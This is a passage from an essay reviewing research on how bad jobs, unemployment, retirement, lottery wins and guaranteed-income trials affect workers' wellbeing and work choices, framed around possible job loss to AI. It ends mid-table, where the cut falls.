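Other researchers define job quality more broadly or leave out the work itself. In *Is it the Past or the Present*, Balogh, De Moortel and colleagues (2024) used 12 features of British jobs, including the type of contract, pension, unpaid overtime, training and whether a union negotiates pay, none of which covers whether the work is dull or exhausting. Some studies also count a worker's own dissatisfaction as a sign of a bad job, which makes it less surprising when they find that people in bad jobs are unhappy.

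A checklist can also miss what matters most to a particular person. Stephen Heidel, a psychiatrist quoted in Psychiatric News' *Finding Job Isn't Direct Path to Better Mental Health*, says that "any one egregious element can make a job unbearable". Marta might put up with low pay and the scanner for years, then find the job intolerable because of a new supervisor.

### People in bad jobs and people without jobs

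The best-known study is by Peter Butterworth and colleagues (2011), who followed 7,155 working-age Australians through seven waves of a national survey. According to Live Science's *A Bad Job Can Be Worse for Health than No Job*, they graded jobs on how demanding, stressful and secure they were, how much control workers had and whether the pay was fair. They also asked participants about symptoms of depression and anxiety.

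Employed people had better mental health than unemployed people on average, but those in the worst jobs did no better than the unemployed. According to Psychiatric News, this held after the researchers adjusted for physical health, education and hardship. The mental health of people in the worst jobs also declined more over time, by about 3 points.

Europe shows a similar pattern. *Is Being Employed Always Better for Mental Wellbeing Than Being Unemployed* (Cortès-Franch, Puig-Barrachina and colleagues, 2019) used a 2010 survey of 15,820 people in 22 countries. It classified jobs as good or low-quality based on earnings, prospects, the work itself, working hours and how much say workers had, then compared workers in each group with unemployed people who wanted a job but had stopped looking.

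In most of Europe, people in low-quality jobs were about as likely to have poor wellbeing as these unemployed people. The exception was in Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands, where men with low-quality jobs had 54% lower odds of poor wellbeing than unemployed men. Good jobs made more difference. Men who had them had 57% to 81% lower odds everywhere except the Nordic countries, though among women good jobs made a clear difference only in eastern and southern Europe. Cortès-Franch and colleagues split their sample by sex and region, so they may have missed some real differences.

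In Denmark, Finland and Sweden, even people in good jobs didn't have significantly better wellbeing than the unemployed. Cortès-Franch and colleagues had expected small differences there because Nordic countries treat unemployed people generously. They also think family roles help explain the differences between men and women. In countries where people expect the husband to earn, a married woman without a job may find a role at home, while a married man without one feels he has failed as the earner.

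American research suggests the opposite. Grzywacz and Dooley (2003), in *"Good jobs" to "bad jobs"*, used two large surveys to rank people from those with "optimal" jobs, through "barely adequate" and "inadequate" ones, to the unemployed. According to Cortès-Franch and colleagues, the study found that people in jobs with poor psychosocial conditions had somewhat better mental wellbeing than people without jobs. They suggest this may be because unemployment benefits are lower in the United States than in Europe, and because the American surveys date from the prosperous late 1990s, when being out of work carried more stigma.

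If this is right, a bad job can look better or worse than unemployment depending on what unemployment is like. We can't infer from the Australian results how American warehouse workers would feel about losing their jobs, because unemployed Americans may have much less to live on than unemployed Australians.

### What happens when unemployed people take bad jobs

Butterworth and colleagues also measured what happened to people who started out unemployed. The last column below subtracts the change among people who stayed unemployed.

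| What unemployed people did | Change in mental health | Compared with staying unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| Moved into a good job | +3.3 | +4.3 |
| Stayed unemployed | −1.0 | – |
| Moved into a poor job | −5.6 | −4.6 |

A poor job seems to have harmed people about as much as a good job helped them. Each effect is roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, judging by the spread of scores in Bargain and colleagues' study, which used the same survey.

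The table tracks people who had just taken a poor job, so it doesn't show that Marta would gain 4.6 points by losing hers. Some of them took the job because they had run out of money or hope, while Marta has had years to get used to hers and make friends there. Daven Morrison, another psychiatrist interviewed by Psychiatric News, wanted to know whether the people in poor jobs had once had better ones. If so, part of the 5.6-point fall could reflect grief for the pay, prestige or security of the old job.

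*The limitations of employment as a tool for social inclusion* (Leach, Butterworth and colleagues, 2010), a smaller Australian study, found a similar pattern for depression. The researchers interviewed people in and around Canberra twice, about four years apart. Of the 90 who were unemployed at first, those who moved into poor jobs had 5.4 times the odds of depression of those who moved into good ones, though with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from about 2 to 14 times. Those who stayed unemployed had 1.6 times the odds of those who moved into good jobs, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. There were no clear differences in anxiety or physical health.

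Questionnaires can make bad jobs look more harmful than they are, because a gloomy person may rate both their job and their mood poorly. Chandola and Zhang (2017), in *Re-employment, job quality, health and allostatic load biomarkers*, therefore used blood tests and other physical measurements. They followed 1,116 unemployed British adults to see who had a job a year later. They looked at five bad features a job could have: low satisfaction, anxiety about work, little autonomy, insecurity, and hourly pay in the lowest quarter.

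Their main outcome was allostatic load, the wear on the body from long-term stress. They used 12 measurements, including blood pressure, cholesterol and signs of inflammation, and counted how many put a person in the riskiest quarter of the sample. The table compares people who found jobs with similar people who stayed unemployed. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Outcome | Good job | Job with one bad feature | Job with two or more |
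|---|---|---|---|
| Allostatic load | 32% lower | 23% lower* | 67% higher* |
| Mental health (0–100) | +5.5 | +3.1* | +2.3 |
| Household income | 49% higher | 38% higher | 50% higher* |

People in the worst jobs had more signs of stress than the unemployed, even though their households had about 50% more income, so a lack of money probably doesn't explain the difference. A job with a single bad feature still seemed better than no job. The problem was jobs that combined bad features, and these were common. Of the 347 people who found work, 143 (41%) had jobs with at least two.

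Chandola and Zhang's mental health results don't fit Butterworth's well. Moving into one of the worst jobs changed mental health by an estimated −2.4 to +7.0 points, so a fall as large as the one in Australia is unlikely. Chandola and Zhang also point out that most people don't know their own cholesterol level, so a bad job could damage someone's health for years before they noticed.

The stress results are also uncertain. Only 26 people in the worst jobs had a full set of measurements, compared with 204 who stayed unemployed. Nobody took blood samples before people started work, so those 26 may already have had worse readings. Chandola and Zhang think this is unlikely, because the people who found work, even bad work, tended to be physically healthier to begin with.

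### Why some studies find that any job is better

The main evidence on the other side comes from Germany. Grün, Hauser and Rhein (2010), in *Is any job better than no job*, followed West Germans who moved from unemployment into full-time work. They judged the new jobs by pay, contract type, satisfaction and how well the job suited the worker. Even after allowing for the extra income, people in bad jobs were often more satisfied with their lives than people who stayed unemployed. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Finding a job* (2008), found the same for low-paid and temporary jobs in both Germany and Britain.

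The exceptions were people who disliked their new jobs and people whose new job was much worse than the one they had before they were unemployed. Neither group became significantly more satisfied with their lives. The second exception suggests that Morrison asked the right question. Someone who goes from translating contracts to picking orders may be unhappy partly because they compare the new job with the old one, while someone who has always picked orders has less to compare it with.

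The Australian and German results may disagree because the studies measured different things. Work that is poorly paid or temporary may still be tolerable to do, while heavy demands and lack of control affect people throughout the working day. Butterworth and colleagues also asked about symptoms of depression and anxiety, whereas Grün and colleagues asked how satisfied people were with their lives. Knabe and colleagues found that unemployed Germans had days as pleasant as workers did but rated their lives much lower. A bad job could plausibly do the reverse, making someone's days worse while making them more satisfied with their life.

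Being able to support yourself seems to matter for the sense of standing a job gives. Research on Germany by Hetschko found that people with jobs were generally more satisfied than the unemployed, but those who still needed welfare payments on top of their wages were less satisfied than other employees. So a very low-paid job may restore only part of the standing people lose when they become unemployed, and someone who lost such a job would then lose less standing.

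### People who lost good jobs and people who lost bad ones

Few studies compare people by the job they lost. *Inequality and the association between involuntary job loss and depressive symptoms* (Berchick, Gallo and colleagues, 2012) comes close. It used Americans' Changing Lives, a survey that follows the same adults over time, to test whether depression after a job loss depended on people's education, income, wealth, home ownership or occupational prestige.

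Losing a job led to fewer depressive symptoms among people in less prestigious occupations and among people with more education. Income, wealth and home ownership made no clear difference.

The result for prestige only indirectly supports the idea that losing a bad job hurts less, because prestige is how highly other people regard an occupation, and job quality is what it is like to do. Surgeons, for example, can be exhausted by their work despite its prestige. The most likely explanation for the result is that people in prestigious jobs have more standing to lose. Daniel was proud to tell strangers that he translated contracts and can no longer do so, whereas Marta may never have enjoyed telling people what she did.

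The education result makes it harder to say who would suffer more. Educated people tend to have prestigious jobs, so the two effects oppose each other for most workers. Daniel's education would soften the loss of his job, but the job's prestige would make it worse. If Marta left school at 16, she has neither the education nor the prestige. If the two effects were about the same size, she and Daniel would suffer roughly equally. The people who suffered most would be those with prestigious jobs and little education, such as someone who started as a shop assistant and now runs the whole chain.

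The more recent *Job loss and psychological distress during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that people who permanently lost their jobs early in the pandemic became more depressed, by a similar amount at every level of education. Among men, the increase was more than four times as large as among those whose employment hadn't changed, and among women it was more than twice as large. The chance of losing a job, however, differed greatly by level of education.

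But people at each level did not necessarily lose the same things. Government compensation was generous but capped, so high earners lost a larger share of their income. The researchers also suggest that better-off people may feel more stigma when they are out of work. Those extra losses could have cancelled out some advantage that educated people would otherwise have had.

Some people can also become less depressed after losing a job even when average depression rises. Stolove, Galatzer-Levy and Bonanno (2017) followed 500 people who had lost jobs and found that 72% had few symptoms of depression before or after. Another 10% became depressed after the loss, 9% were depressed throughout, and 9% had been depressed before and then recovered. The people who recovered are the most likely to have been relieved by losing their jobs, and there were nearly as many of them as people who became depressed.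 But depression often lifts by itself, so some of those who recovered would probably have done so anyway.

Chadi and Hetschko found that people in Germany who lost their jobs became more satisfied with their family life but much less satisfied with their income. If nobody replaced Marta's wage, we would expect her to see more of her grandson but worry more about the rent.

### Retirement from good and bad jobs

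Retirement is in some ways a better test, because a pension replaces much of the lost pay and people leave work for good, as they might if AI took their jobs. Retirees usually know the date in advance and live among other retired people, which makes the change easier, but that is true whether their jobs were good or bad. Comparing retirees with each other can therefore show how much the job itself matters.

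The best data come from the GAZEL study, which sent yearly questionnaires to employees of France's national gas and electricity company. *Self-rated health before and after retirement in France (GAZEL)*, by Westerlund and colleagues, tracked 14,714 of them for up to seven years before and after they retired. The share who rated their health as less than good fell from 19.2% in the year before retirement to 14.3% in the year after. This improvement was like becoming eight to ten years younger, and it lasted all seven years.

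People with poor working conditions improved most, while people who had a high-grade job with low demands and high satisfaction didn't improve at all. This is fairly direct evidence that leaving a bad job brings more relief than leaving a good one. It doesn't show that leaving a good job did harm, since the people with ideal jobs continued as before.

Rank by itself made almost no difference to the effect of retirement, which lowered the odds of poor health by 30% among high-grade employees and 28% among low-grade ones. This may be consistent with Berchick's finding that prestige matters, because Paul and colleagues found that retired people had nearly as much status as workers. A senior engineer who retires may therefore keep the standing that one who is laid off would lose. If so, working conditions matter whenever someone stops work, and prestige also matters when losing the job lowers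 their standing.

Westerlund, Vahtera and colleagues (2010) found, in *Effect of retirement on major chronic conditions and fatigue*, that among 14,104 employees the odds of mental fatigue fell by 81% between the year before retirement and the year after. The odds of physical fatigue fell by 73%, and those of depressive symptoms by 40%. A quarter of employees had depressive symptoms in the year before they retired, so this would mean a drop to about 17%. Heart disease, diabetes and lung disease kept increasing with age as before.

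Fatigue fell most among people who already had one of these illnesses. Someone who is ill may have to keep up with everyone else at work, but can rest when they need to after retiring. Marta's bad knee isn't one of the illnesses in the study, but the same reasoning applies to her. How hard a job is depends partly on the person doing it, so losing the same night shift could bring one person much more relief than another.

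These employees had unusually good terms, with secure jobs, retirement at about 55 on average and often a nearly full pension. Even the bad jobs in the study were better than many jobs in warehouses and care homes, so workers there might feel more relief if they got similar terms, but they might feel none without the pension.

### Whether people find more purpose after a bad job

A person can feel less tired without finding life worthwhile. *The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life*, by Yemiscigil and colleagues, used data on 8,113 older Americans, who rated how much they agreed with statements such as "I have a sense of direction and purpose in life".

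A simple comparison suggests that retirement takes purpose away, because retired people scored 0.21 SD lower than workers of similar age. But people who already feel aimless, or who have just lost a husband or wife, may retire sooner. To get around this, Yemiscigil and colleagues used the rules of Social Security, the American state pension. People can first claim reduced benefits at 62 and full benefits at some point between 65 and 67. Turning 62 makes people more likely to retire, but there is no obvious reason why it should otherwise change their sense of purpose. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

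effect of retiring = jump in purpose at the age limit / jump in the share of people retired

Reaching 62 raised the share of people retired by about 17 percentage points. If, for example, average sense of purpose rose by 0.05 SD at 62, retiring would have raised it by 0.05 / 0.17, or about 0.29 SD, among people who retired because they reached that age. Yemiscigil and colleagues combined both age limits, allowed for gradual changes with age, and estimated that retiring raised people's sense of purpose by about 0.3 SD, though the true effect could be anywhere from slightly above zero to nearly 0.6 SD.

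This result is surprising if almost everyone would lose meaning without work. But the estimate applies only to people who retired because they had reached one of these ages, and those who did so at 62 had worse jobs than most. They were 44% less likely than the whole sample to have been highly satisfied with their jobs, 48% less likely to have above-average earnings and 36% less likely to have a degree. Yemiscigil and colleagues conclude that the gain came from disadvantaged people leaving jobs they disliked.

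That conclusion goes a little further than the evidence. The study identified what kind of people retired at 62, but didn't measure the gain separately for people leaving good and bad jobs. The average also includes those who retired at the later limit, who had fairly typical jobs. So we know that a group with many dissatisfied workers gained purpose on average, but we don't know whether a similar group of satisfied workers would have gained less. The gain was clearest in the first four years. After that it was about 0.2 SD and no longer statistically significant, so some of it may have been the novelty of being free.

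The Centre for Ageing Better, a British charity, describes an evidence review that found that people with more satisfying jobs were more likely to see their wellbeing drop when they retired. Together with the French results, this finding makes it likely that Daniel would lose more than Marta if both could retire on a good pension.

### Illness, poverty and savings

Poor health may lead people into bad jobs, which is one reason to doubt that the jobs cause the harm. Leach and colleagues found that unemployed people's health affected whether they later got a job and what kind. If depressed people can get only bad jobs, those jobs will seem to cause depression even if they do no damage. Losing such a job wouldn't make these people feel much better, because the job didn't cause their depression.

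Past hardship could have the same effect. Balogh and colleagues tested this by adding up how long British employees had been unemployed earlier in their lives. Insecure, low-quality employment was still linked to low wellbeing after they accounted for this, so past unemployment doesn't fully explain the link. However, they found no such link with psychological distress, which is closer to what Butterworth and colleagues measured. The French retirement studies are less vulnerable to this problem because they compare people's health before and after they stopped work. If their jobs hadn't affected their health, we wouldn't expect it to improve just as they left.

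The unemployed people in these studies were also often poor, which biases the comparison in the other direction by making unemployment look worse. If someone in a bad job does only as well as someone on unemployment benefit, despite earning a wage, the unemployed person might well have done better with the same income. If governments replaced most of the wages that people lost to AI, losing a bad job could bring more relief than the Australian and British results suggest.

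But people in bad jobs tend to have the least to fall back on. Kelly (2025) says in *America's job-quality crisis* that low pay, poor prospects and unstable schedules often go together in American jobs, especially for workers without degrees. Low pay leaves little to save, and a schedule that changes every week makes it hard to plan. Berchick and colleagues did not find that wealth protected workers, but savings did seem to protect older American workers in a study by Gallo and colleagues, which *Wealth and depression* covers. People close to retirement may depend more on savings because they have less time to earn back what they lose.

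Marta could therefore get the most relief from losing her job and also be the least able to afford losing it. The American shop and restaurant workers Schneider and colleagues surveyed in 2020 were in much the same position, and how they fared depended heavily on their benefits.

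## What lottery winners do about work

If Marta won the lottery, her money problems would end, but her job at the warehouse would still be open to her. She could quit, drop to three shifts a week or carry on as before. Her choice would be better evidence of what the job is worth to her than her answer to a survey question, because she would have to live with the consequences.

Lottery wins help researchers study how money affects work because luck decides who gets the money. Comparing people with and without savings doesn't isolate that effect, since the two groups differ in many other ways, including how much they like to work. People who win $200,000 and people who win $10,000 in the same draw differ only by chance. Winners also haven't been dismissed from their jobs, so those who stop working do so by choice.

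In other ways, winners are a poor guide to a world where AI does most jobs. They can keep their jobs, and nearly everyone around them still works. Winners who quit may have nobody to see during the workday, and some may stay only because people expect it. Winning also gives them more bargaining power at work. With $500,000 in the bank, Marta could refuse the night shift, because her manager would know that she could afford to leave. If AI took her job, the same money would pay her rent but would no longer give her that bargaining power.

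### Why most winners keep working even though earnings fall

Surveys generally find that 85% to 89% of lottery winners keep working. *Gambling Windfall Decisions* (Furaker and Hedenus, 2009) found that fewer than 12% of Swedish winners surveyed in 2005 had quit. About 24% had taken unpaid full-time leave and 16% had shortened their hours, and some had done more than one of these. The other 62% had done none of them.

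American tax records seem to contradict this. Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023), in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, studied 90,731 people aged 21 to 64 who won at least $30,000 in a state lottery between 1999 and 2016. They compared changes in the winners' earnings with changes among people who would win later. For each extra dollar of yearly income from the prize, households earned about 52 cents less. This change in earnings per dollar of unearned income is called the marginal propensity to earn.

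A drop of 52 cents per dollar of new income was usually much less than half of a winner's earnings, because the new income was much smaller than the old wage. The average prize was worth about $7,500 a year to each adult, so earnings fell by about $3,900, or 11% of the winners' average wage. If six winners in a hundred quit and the other 94 earned 5% less, total earnings would fall by about 11% and 94 people would still have jobs. The real split was similar, with Golosov and colleagues attributing about half of the fall in winners' wages to people who stopped working and the rest to people who kept working but earned less.

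To turn a lump sum into yearly income, Golosov and colleagues assumed that winners spread the money evenly until they are 80 and earn 2.5% interest on what is left:

yearly income = prize × [r / (1 + r)] / [1 − 1 / (1 + r)^n]

Here r is the interest rate and n is the number of years the money has to last. For a 44-year-old, about the average age of the winners, n is 37, and a prize of $100,000 after tax provides about $4,070 a year. That prize reduced yearly earnings by about $2,300, or 57 cents per dollar provided. Using every winner's actual age gives 52 cents. For each dollar, households also spent about 58 cents more and paid about 11 cents less tax on their earnings. The dollar plus the tax saving comes to $1.11, which roughly matches the $1.10 of lost earnings and extra spending.

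Most winners couldn't have afforded to retire. Half of them received less than $43,600 per adult after tax, enough to provide about $1,900 a year. Only one in twenty received more than about $18,100 a year, roughly half the average wage. The fact that winners keep working therefore doesn't contradict surveys in which most people say they would give up their jobs for a guaranteed income, because very few winners get anything like the incomes in those surveys.

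But small prizes can't be the whole explanation. In *Work Centrality and Post-Award Work Behavior of Lottery Winners* (2004), Arvey, Harpaz and Liao surveyed 117 winners in Ohio and Iowa who had won $3.63 million on average, and most of them still worked. Only 16% of the winners they contacted replied, and people who had quit may have been less interested in a questionnaire about work. Arvey and colleagues also mention a 1978 study by Kaplan in which nearly 80% of people who won $1 million quit, compared with about 25% of those who won $50,000, though $1 million bought several times as much then as it does now.

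In *Labor Supply Effects of Winning a Lottery* (2015), Picchio, Suetens and van Ours found that Dutch lottery winners reduced their hours but weren't significantly less likely to have a job. According to IZA, the research institute that published the study, a prize of €100,000 lowered earnings by €1,160 in the first year after the win and €1,770 in the third. IZA suggests the drop may have grown because people needed time to arrange shorter hours.

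### Why Swedish winners cut back less

The Swedish evidence on earnings is better than the American evidence in one respect, because researchers know who had the same chance of winning. In one lottery, people whose scratch card wins them a spot on a morning television show draw another ticket there, and luck alone determines whether they win 50,000 kronor or 5 million.

*The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2015) studied winners of three such lotteries. For every 100 kronor won, winners earned about 1.07 kronor less in each of the next five years. A prize of a million kronor, about $140,000, made them 2 percentage points less likely to be working and reduced the average working week by 1.3 hours. Earnings were still lower ten years later. More of the fall in earnings came from shorter hours than from quitting, and the share from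 shorter hours grew over time.

Golosov and colleagues compare Swedish and American lottery winners using the whole household's earnings before tax. They estimate that these earnings fall by 33 cents per dollar won in Sweden and 52 cents in the United States. Cesarini and colleagues' lower Swedish estimate, a lifetime marginal propensity to earn of −0.11, counts only the winner's own earnings after tax, so it isn't directly comparable with the American figure.

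Some of the remaining gap could come from the methods. When Cesarini and colleagues ignored who was in which draw and compared the same people before and after they won, their estimate rose by about 50%. Golosov and colleagues had to rely on the timing of wins, because American tax records don't show who entered the same draw. If that inflated their estimate by the same proportion, the true American figure would be about 35 cents, close to the Swedish one. They got nearly the same answer with several comparison groups, which is reassuring, but none of those groups consisted of people in the same draw.

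In both countries, winners cut back on work more than their spouses did. Married American winners earned 64 cents less in wages for each extra dollar, and their spouses earned 22 cents less. Perhaps money gives more freedom to the person who owns it than to someone who shares their home, which would matter to anyone who depends on a partner's income. But the American winners were also more often the main earner, so they had more earnings to give up.

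### Whether low earners cut back most

In dollars, winners with low incomes cut their earnings least, though we might expect them to cut back most if people in bad jobs were keenest to leave. Golosov and colleagues divided winners into four groups by their household's income per adult before the win. For every $100 won, yearly earnings fell by about $1.30 in the lowest quarter and $3.10 in the highest. The table applies these rates to a win of $1 million after tax. Its figures for earnings without a win are approximate because they average separate figures for men and women.

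| | Lowest income quarter | All winners | Highest income quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in yearly earnings per $100 won | $1.30 | $2.30 | $3.10 |
| Fall after a $1 million win | $13,000 | $23,000 | $31,000 |
| Yearly earnings without a win | $14,000 | $34,000 | $61,000 |
| Fall as a share of those earnings | 93% | 68% | 51% |

The ranking reverses when the cuts are measured as a share of earnings. With a $100,000 win, the same rates give cuts of about 9% in the lowest quarter and 5% in the highest. The dollar amounts for a $1 million win are probably too high, because people respond less to each extra dollar as prizes grow. Earnings fell by more than $5.50 per $100 won for prizes below $300,000, but by less than $1 per $100 won for prizes above $1 million.

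Low-income winners were also more likely to stop working altogether. An extra $100,000 lowered their chance of having a job by 5.2 percentage points, compared with 2.3 points for winners in the highest income quarter. This seems to support the idea that people in bad jobs are the most eager to leave them.

But the same prize replaces a larger share of a low earner's wages. The $4,070 a year from a $100,000 win is about 29% of a $14,000 wage but only 7% of a $61,000 one. Low earners may have cut back more because they could afford to, whatever they thought of their jobs.

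The marginal propensity to earn, which is how much people cut their earnings for each extra dollar of unearned income, was 31 cents in the lowest-earning quarter of winners and 67 cents in the highest. Suppose a payment replaced half of everyone's earnings and people responded at those rates. Low earners would cut their earnings by about 15% and high earners by about 34%. Taxes explain part of the difference, since high earners lose less take-home pay for each dollar of earnings they give up, but the after-tax figures are still about 27 and 50 cents.

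Low earners instead spent more of the money, about 73 cents of each dollar compared with 50 cents in the highest quarter. Marta might well replace her car and pay off her debts before she gave up any shifts. Among winners aged 62 to 64, who were close to retirement, $100,000 raised the chance of leaving work for at least a year by about 4 percentage points in both the lowest and highest quarters.

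Low income is also a crude measure of a bad job, so researchers who want to know whether people leave bad jobs have to ask about the jobs themselves. Because earnings of $14,000 are less than a full-time job at the federal minimum wage pays, the lowest quarter must include many people who worked part-time or for part of the year, some of them in jobs they liked.

### Which jobs winners leave

*At the End of the Rainbow* (Hedenus, 2011) reports a survey of 420 Swedish lottery winners. Winners were more likely to quit if they were older, found their jobs physically strenuous, or felt they had no control over their hours. They were more likely to shorten their hours if they were blue-collar workers or didn't think they had good colleagues, and more likely to take unpaid leave if their workplaces offered little training.

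Marta is 58, does physical work and can't choose her shifts, so these results suggest she is the sort of winner who would quit. Hedenus's findings are the best lottery evidence that losing work would relieve some people of toil. The finding about colleagues also fits Jahoda's theory, since people with good company at work had more reason to stay. But if fewer than 12% of 420 winners quit, that is at most about 50 people, a small sample for working out which features of a job led them to quit.

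Arvey and colleagues tested whether work centrality, meaning how important work is in someone's life, mattered too. They measured it with statements such as "Life is worth living only when people get absorbed in work". Winners who scored higher were more likely to keep working, even after accounting for occupation, education and job satisfaction. This difference was greater among people with bigger prizes, which makes sense because someone who wins a small amount may have to keep working whatever they think of it.

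Winners answered these questions after deciding whether to work, sometimes many years later. Someone who has quit and enjoys not working may play down how much work used to matter to them, so quitting could partly explain their answers. The job satisfaction answers have the same problem, because people who had quit were rating a job from memory.

Occupation also seems to matter. Arvey and colleagues report that in Kaplan's surveys, professionals, managers and skilled tradespeople were the most likely to stay in their jobs, while labourers, machine operators and sales workers were less likely to. Daniel would probably keep translating, at least part-time.

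### Leaving a job without leaving work

Some winners want a different job. In *Economically Forced to Work*, Paulsen (2008) complains that researchers who ask people what they would do after a big win often count everyone who would keep working as committed to work, even those who would quit their current job.

Golosov and colleagues looked at winners who remained employees. An extra $10,000 a year didn't make them change employers more often, but it did affect where they went. They became about 2 percentage points more likely to move to a firm with lower average wages, and about 2 points less likely to move to one with higher wages. Golosov and colleagues suspect that these winners accepted lower pay in return for better conditions, and say that this agrees with British survey research by Haywood, in *Too Rich to Do the Dirty Work?*

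Winners in the lowest income quarter moved to lower-paying firms more often, while those in the highest quarter mainly stopped moving up. Some low earners may therefore have used their winnings to get a better job, which is what critics such as Morris wanted for them, but tax records don't show what the new jobs were like. Swedish winners, however, were no more likely than other people to change employer or occupation.

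Others start a business. *How Wealth and Age Interact to Affect Entrepreneurship* (d'Astous, Mikhed and colleagues, 2025) found that lottery winners in a Canadian province earned about 4 cents less in wages a year for each dollar won, whatever their age. But an extra $100,000 made winners under 55 about 1.5 percentage points more likely to own an incorporated business, and older winners 2.3 points less likely. The younger winners were partly replacing wage work with their own businesses, while the older ones were retiring.

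In Sweden, lottery winners became less likely to be self-employed. In the United States, more winners started businesses that made under $15,000 a year, but self-employment income fell overall. Still, at least some people who leave their jobs after a win want more control over their work, which could be harder to get if AI could run the same business more cheaply.

### Whether the money made winners happier

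Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw and analysed 3,362 responses. They compared people who had the same chance of winning each prize but won different amounts. They published their analysis plan before seeing any answers, so they couldn't pick whichever result looked best.

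Lindqvist and colleagues found that each $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations. The effect didn't fade over the years, which counts against the idea that people soon get used to having more money. It seems to have come largely from winners feeling better about their finances. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller and couldn't be distinguished from zero. Knabe and colleagues found a similar split between life satisfaction and daily mood among unemployed Germans.

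The average Swedish winner worked only about an hour less a week for each $100,000 won. That is too small a change to show how stopping work altogether affects people's moods. So although we might have expected winners to be happier if work is mostly toil, since they could afford to do less of it, the happiness result is only weak evidence against that view.

The life satisfaction result gives a rough estimate of how much money would make up for losing a job. By Layard and De Neve's benchmark, being unemployed lowers life satisfaction by about 0.3 SD even when income stays the same. At 0.037 SD per $100,000, offsetting that would take about $800,000, on top of replacing the lost wages. The estimate combines data on Swedish winners with data on unemployed people elsewhere, and depends on the eighth $100,000 raising satisfaction as much as the first. Even if it is off by half, Daniel would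 need several hundred thousand dollars beyond his full salary to be as satisfied with his life as before.

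## What trials of free cash and of paid work have found

A lottery prize usually comes as a lump sum, and only people who buy tickets can win one. If AI took over most jobs, a government would be more likely to pay people a modest amount every month. Researchers have tried this on a small scale by paying randomly chosen people regularly and comparing them with similar people who got little or nothing. Two other trials gave people paid work. One of these also gave some people the same money without the work, which tests whether a job provides anything besides the wage.

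### A thousand dollars a month in Illinois and Texas

In November 2020, two non-profits, one around Chicago and one around Dallas, began paying 1,000 people with low incomes $1,000 a month each. The payments lasted three years and had no conditions. Another 2,000 people, the comparison group, got $50 a month each. Participants were aged 21 to 40, and 58% had a job at the start. Their household income averaged about $29,900 a year, so the larger payment raised it by about 40%.

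Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, found that recipients were about 4 percentage points less likely to have a job than the comparison group and worked about 1.4 fewer hours a week on average. Excluding the payments, recipients' individual income was about $1,800 a year lower, or 16 cents for each extra dollar received. Partners cut their hours by a similar amount, so household income excluding the payments fell by about 29 cents per dollar.

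Most recipients probably didn't change their hours. If four people in a hundred gave up a 40-hour job and the other 96 carried on as before, average hours would fall by 1.6 a week (0.04 × 40), which would explain the whole drop. Vivalt and colleagues also conclude that most of the effect came from people not having a job, and point out that many low-paid jobs have inflexible hours. At the start of the trial, 44% of participants with jobs wanted to work more or fewer hours. Marta might want to give up one night a week, but the warehouse may require her to work all five if she wants to keep the job.

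Participants also used a phone app to record what they did on one weekday and one weekend day each month. Recipients used most of their freed time for leisure and some for travel other than commuting. They didn't spend noticeably more time on childcare, exercise or self-improvement. They were more interested in starting a business, but not clearly more likely to have started one. In Jacobs's survey, by contrast, many workers expected to volunteer, care for others or start a business if they had a basic income. An hour or two a week may be too little time for any of these, or people may overestimate how much they would do.

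Some recipients may have needed the rest. Recipients were about 4 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to report a health problem or disability that limited their work, though the difference was no longer statistically significant near the end of the trial. The payments probably didn't make them ill. Vivalt and colleagues suggest that recipients may have seen doctors more and got more diagnoses, or that some people out of work came to think of themselves as disabled because that carried less stigma than being unemployed.

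### Why the money didn't lead to better jobs

People who received $1,000 a month did not have better jobs than the comparison group, though the money could have let them turn down a bad job and wait for a better one. Vivalt and colleagues combined 35 measures of job quality, including pay, benefits, irregular shifts, discrimination and stress. Their results rule out an overall improvement of more than 0.022 standard deviations and a rise in pay of more than 60 cents an hour.

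Recipients took slightly longer to find work, with an average spell without a job of about 8.6 months, compared with 7.8 months in the comparison group. Recipients were more likely to apply for jobs, but on average sent fewer applications. The payments did not raise hourly wages, although economists who forecast the results had expected them to.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes a basic income would give workers more bargaining power. But the recipients were spread over 19 counties, and a warehouse doesn't improve a night shift just because one person turns it down. If everyone nearby had the same payment, the warehouse might struggle to fill the shift and have to offer better terms, as long as it still needed workers.

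### Whether the money improved wellbeing

Recipients had higher wellbeing than the comparison group in the first year. By the second year the difference was small and no longer significant, and by the end recipients scored slightly lower, though that could easily be chance. Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *Does Income Affect Health?*, found that stress and access to food also improved a lot at first, but the gains didn't last. Mental health was no better after the first year, and physical health didn't improve at all, although recipients used more hospital and dental care.

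Swedish lottery winners, by contrast, remained more satisfied with their lives many years later. Perhaps a large prize gives lasting security that three years of payments can't. The first year of the American trial also overlapped with the worst of the pandemic, when extra money may have been unusually helpful.

We can learn little from the trial about how leaving work affects people, because so few left. Even if the four in a hundred recipients who gave up work had each gained or lost a full SD of wellbeing, a very large change, the average for all recipients would have moved by only 0.04 SD, too little for a trial of this size to detect reliably.

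### Which recipients worked less

People above the poverty line seem to have reduced their earnings more than people below it, a pattern that Golosov and colleagues also found among lottery winners. Recipients without a university degree, those in their twenties and those without children also seem to have cut back more. Vivalt and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory, because comparing many groups will produce some differences by chance.

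People without degrees, who tend to have worse jobs, cut back more on work, but people below the poverty line cut back less, even though their jobs are probably worse too. These results are hard to reconcile if people cut back mainly because their jobs were bad. Need may be a better explanation, since a parent who can barely pay the rent can't afford to give up even an unpleasant job. None of these comparisons groups people by job quality, so they can't show whether someone like Marta would be more likely to leave than someone like Daniel.

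Recipients of the payments came to value work slightly more and to take a more negative view of people who don't work, according to a companion study that Vivalt and colleagues describe. If people valued work only because they needed the wage, we would expect the opposite. But three years may be too short to change attitudes that people have held since childhood, and recipients may have wanted to show that the money hadn't made them lazy.

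### Smaller American trials

Several other American trials gave people less money or gave it for a shorter time. The table shows their main findings about work, as Vivalt and colleagues report them.

| Trial | Who got the money | Payment | Comparison group | Result for work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
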